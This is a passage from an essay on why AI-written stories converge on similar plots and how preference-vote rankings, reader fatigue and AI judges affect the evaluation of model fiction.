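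D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, collected human and automatic judgements of how similar stories by ten models were. AI stories resembled each other more than human stories did. The most advanced models produced something like an average story, close to many individual human stories but without the range of human writers as a group. Telling the models what to avoid hardly made their stories more varied, and neither did raising their temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) found that novels by popular Chinese models had similar plots, often about a hero who sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs.

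Preference training is an obvious possible cause of the sameness. Marco and colleagues cite research in which it reduced a measure of linguistic originality by about 30%, and *Narrative Flattening* (2026) traces the loss of variety in AI fiction to post-training, the stage that includes preference training. But that stage also includes other steps, such as training models on sample answers, so these findings don't show that raters' votes caused the sameness. The example of the ten stories shows only that the votes wouldn't prevent it.

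How similar AI texts are also depends on how people use the models. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a different author's biography for each text. The texts' average similarity score fell from 0.682 with simple instructions to 0.580, and it fell in all three genres tested. By the researchers' measure, the AI texts then varied more within a genre than the human ones. Most people who ask a chatbot for a story don't supply a biography, so the experiment is better evidence of what the models can do than of what readers usually get.

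### Whether readers get tired of it

The table of enjoyment subtracts a point for each repetition, but that is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured the actual drop for AI fiction. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on variety in AI output, says that people value the unpredictable shifts of tone and rhythm in human writing because they prevent monotony. That is consistent with readers tiring of AI prose, but it doesn't show how soon they do, or whether they then choose something else.

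In the closest experiment, *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Meskin, Phelan and colleagues repeatedly showed students paintings by Thomas Kinkade, known for his glowing cottages, and by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. The students liked the Kinkades less when they had seen them more often, but exposure didn't have this effect for the Millais paintings. If exposure also makes readers like AI stories less, a single vote overrates those stories.

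Repetition doesn't always put people off. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people didn't tire of an agreeable chatbot, and many readers of romances and detective novels want each book to follow the same plan. Those readers might see B's variety as a fault. But romance readers choose their formula and can turn to another genre when they want a change, whereas switching chatbots won't help much if most models write about Elias.

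A researcher could measure fatigue by having people read and rate one story a day for ten days. Some would read stories all by one model, and others would read stories by ten human writers. She could then offer everyone an eleventh story from either source. Falling ratings for the model's stories, and few requests for another, would show that the first day's ratings had overrated the model. She would need to shuffle the order of the stories for each reader, so that a weak story on the ninth day didn't look like fatigue.

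### A score for each audience

People who equate quality with approval can reply that tastes differ, so a single ranking was always a mistake. A site like Arena could instead publish separate scores for trained writers, general readers, romance fans and any other group that wanted one. The experts' 27% and the general readers' 57% would then both be correct, each for its own audience. Stories would also become more varied, because developers would write for different audiences.

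The first half of this reply works fairly well for trained writers, who mostly agreed with each other, but badly for general readers. With a kappa of 0.08, two general readers picked at random would agree on about 55% of the pairs, compared with about 51% by chance. Their 57% is an average over people who want different things or who weren't reading carefully, and the score doesn't show which. Smaller audiences might help. Among the seven students who compared AI stories, one chose the story by the model designed to reason at length in 37% of pairs and another in 80%, a gap too wide to be chance. But detecting this took 60 pairs per student, and few volunteers will read 120 stories.

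Developers who use an AI judge in place of each audience could miss how divided readers are. In the same study, the AI judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, while the students split their votes about 55 to 45. The researchers had chosen this judge because it had agreed reasonably well with people's ratings of earlier stories.

Separate scores for romance fans and other readers don't address repetition, because ten copies of the Elias story can win ten comparisons in either group. The remedy is to ask people to compare ten stories by one chatbot with ten by another. This is still a preference vote, so someone who equates quality with approval can accept it without changing their view. Reading twenty 400-word stories takes over half an hour, but an editor choosing an anthology would have to do something similar.

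Even that vote would miss part of what worried Doshi and Hauser. They compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI while the range of stories available to everyone shrinks. Suppose ten thousand people each read the Elias story once, so none of them is tired of it, and they all enjoy it and vote sincerely. A few hundred of them may have loved one of the odder stories that B wrote. If developers stop training models like B because they lose comparisons, those readers will never see the story they would have voted for. Someone who equates quality with approval may overlook this loss, because everyone enjoyed the story they did read.
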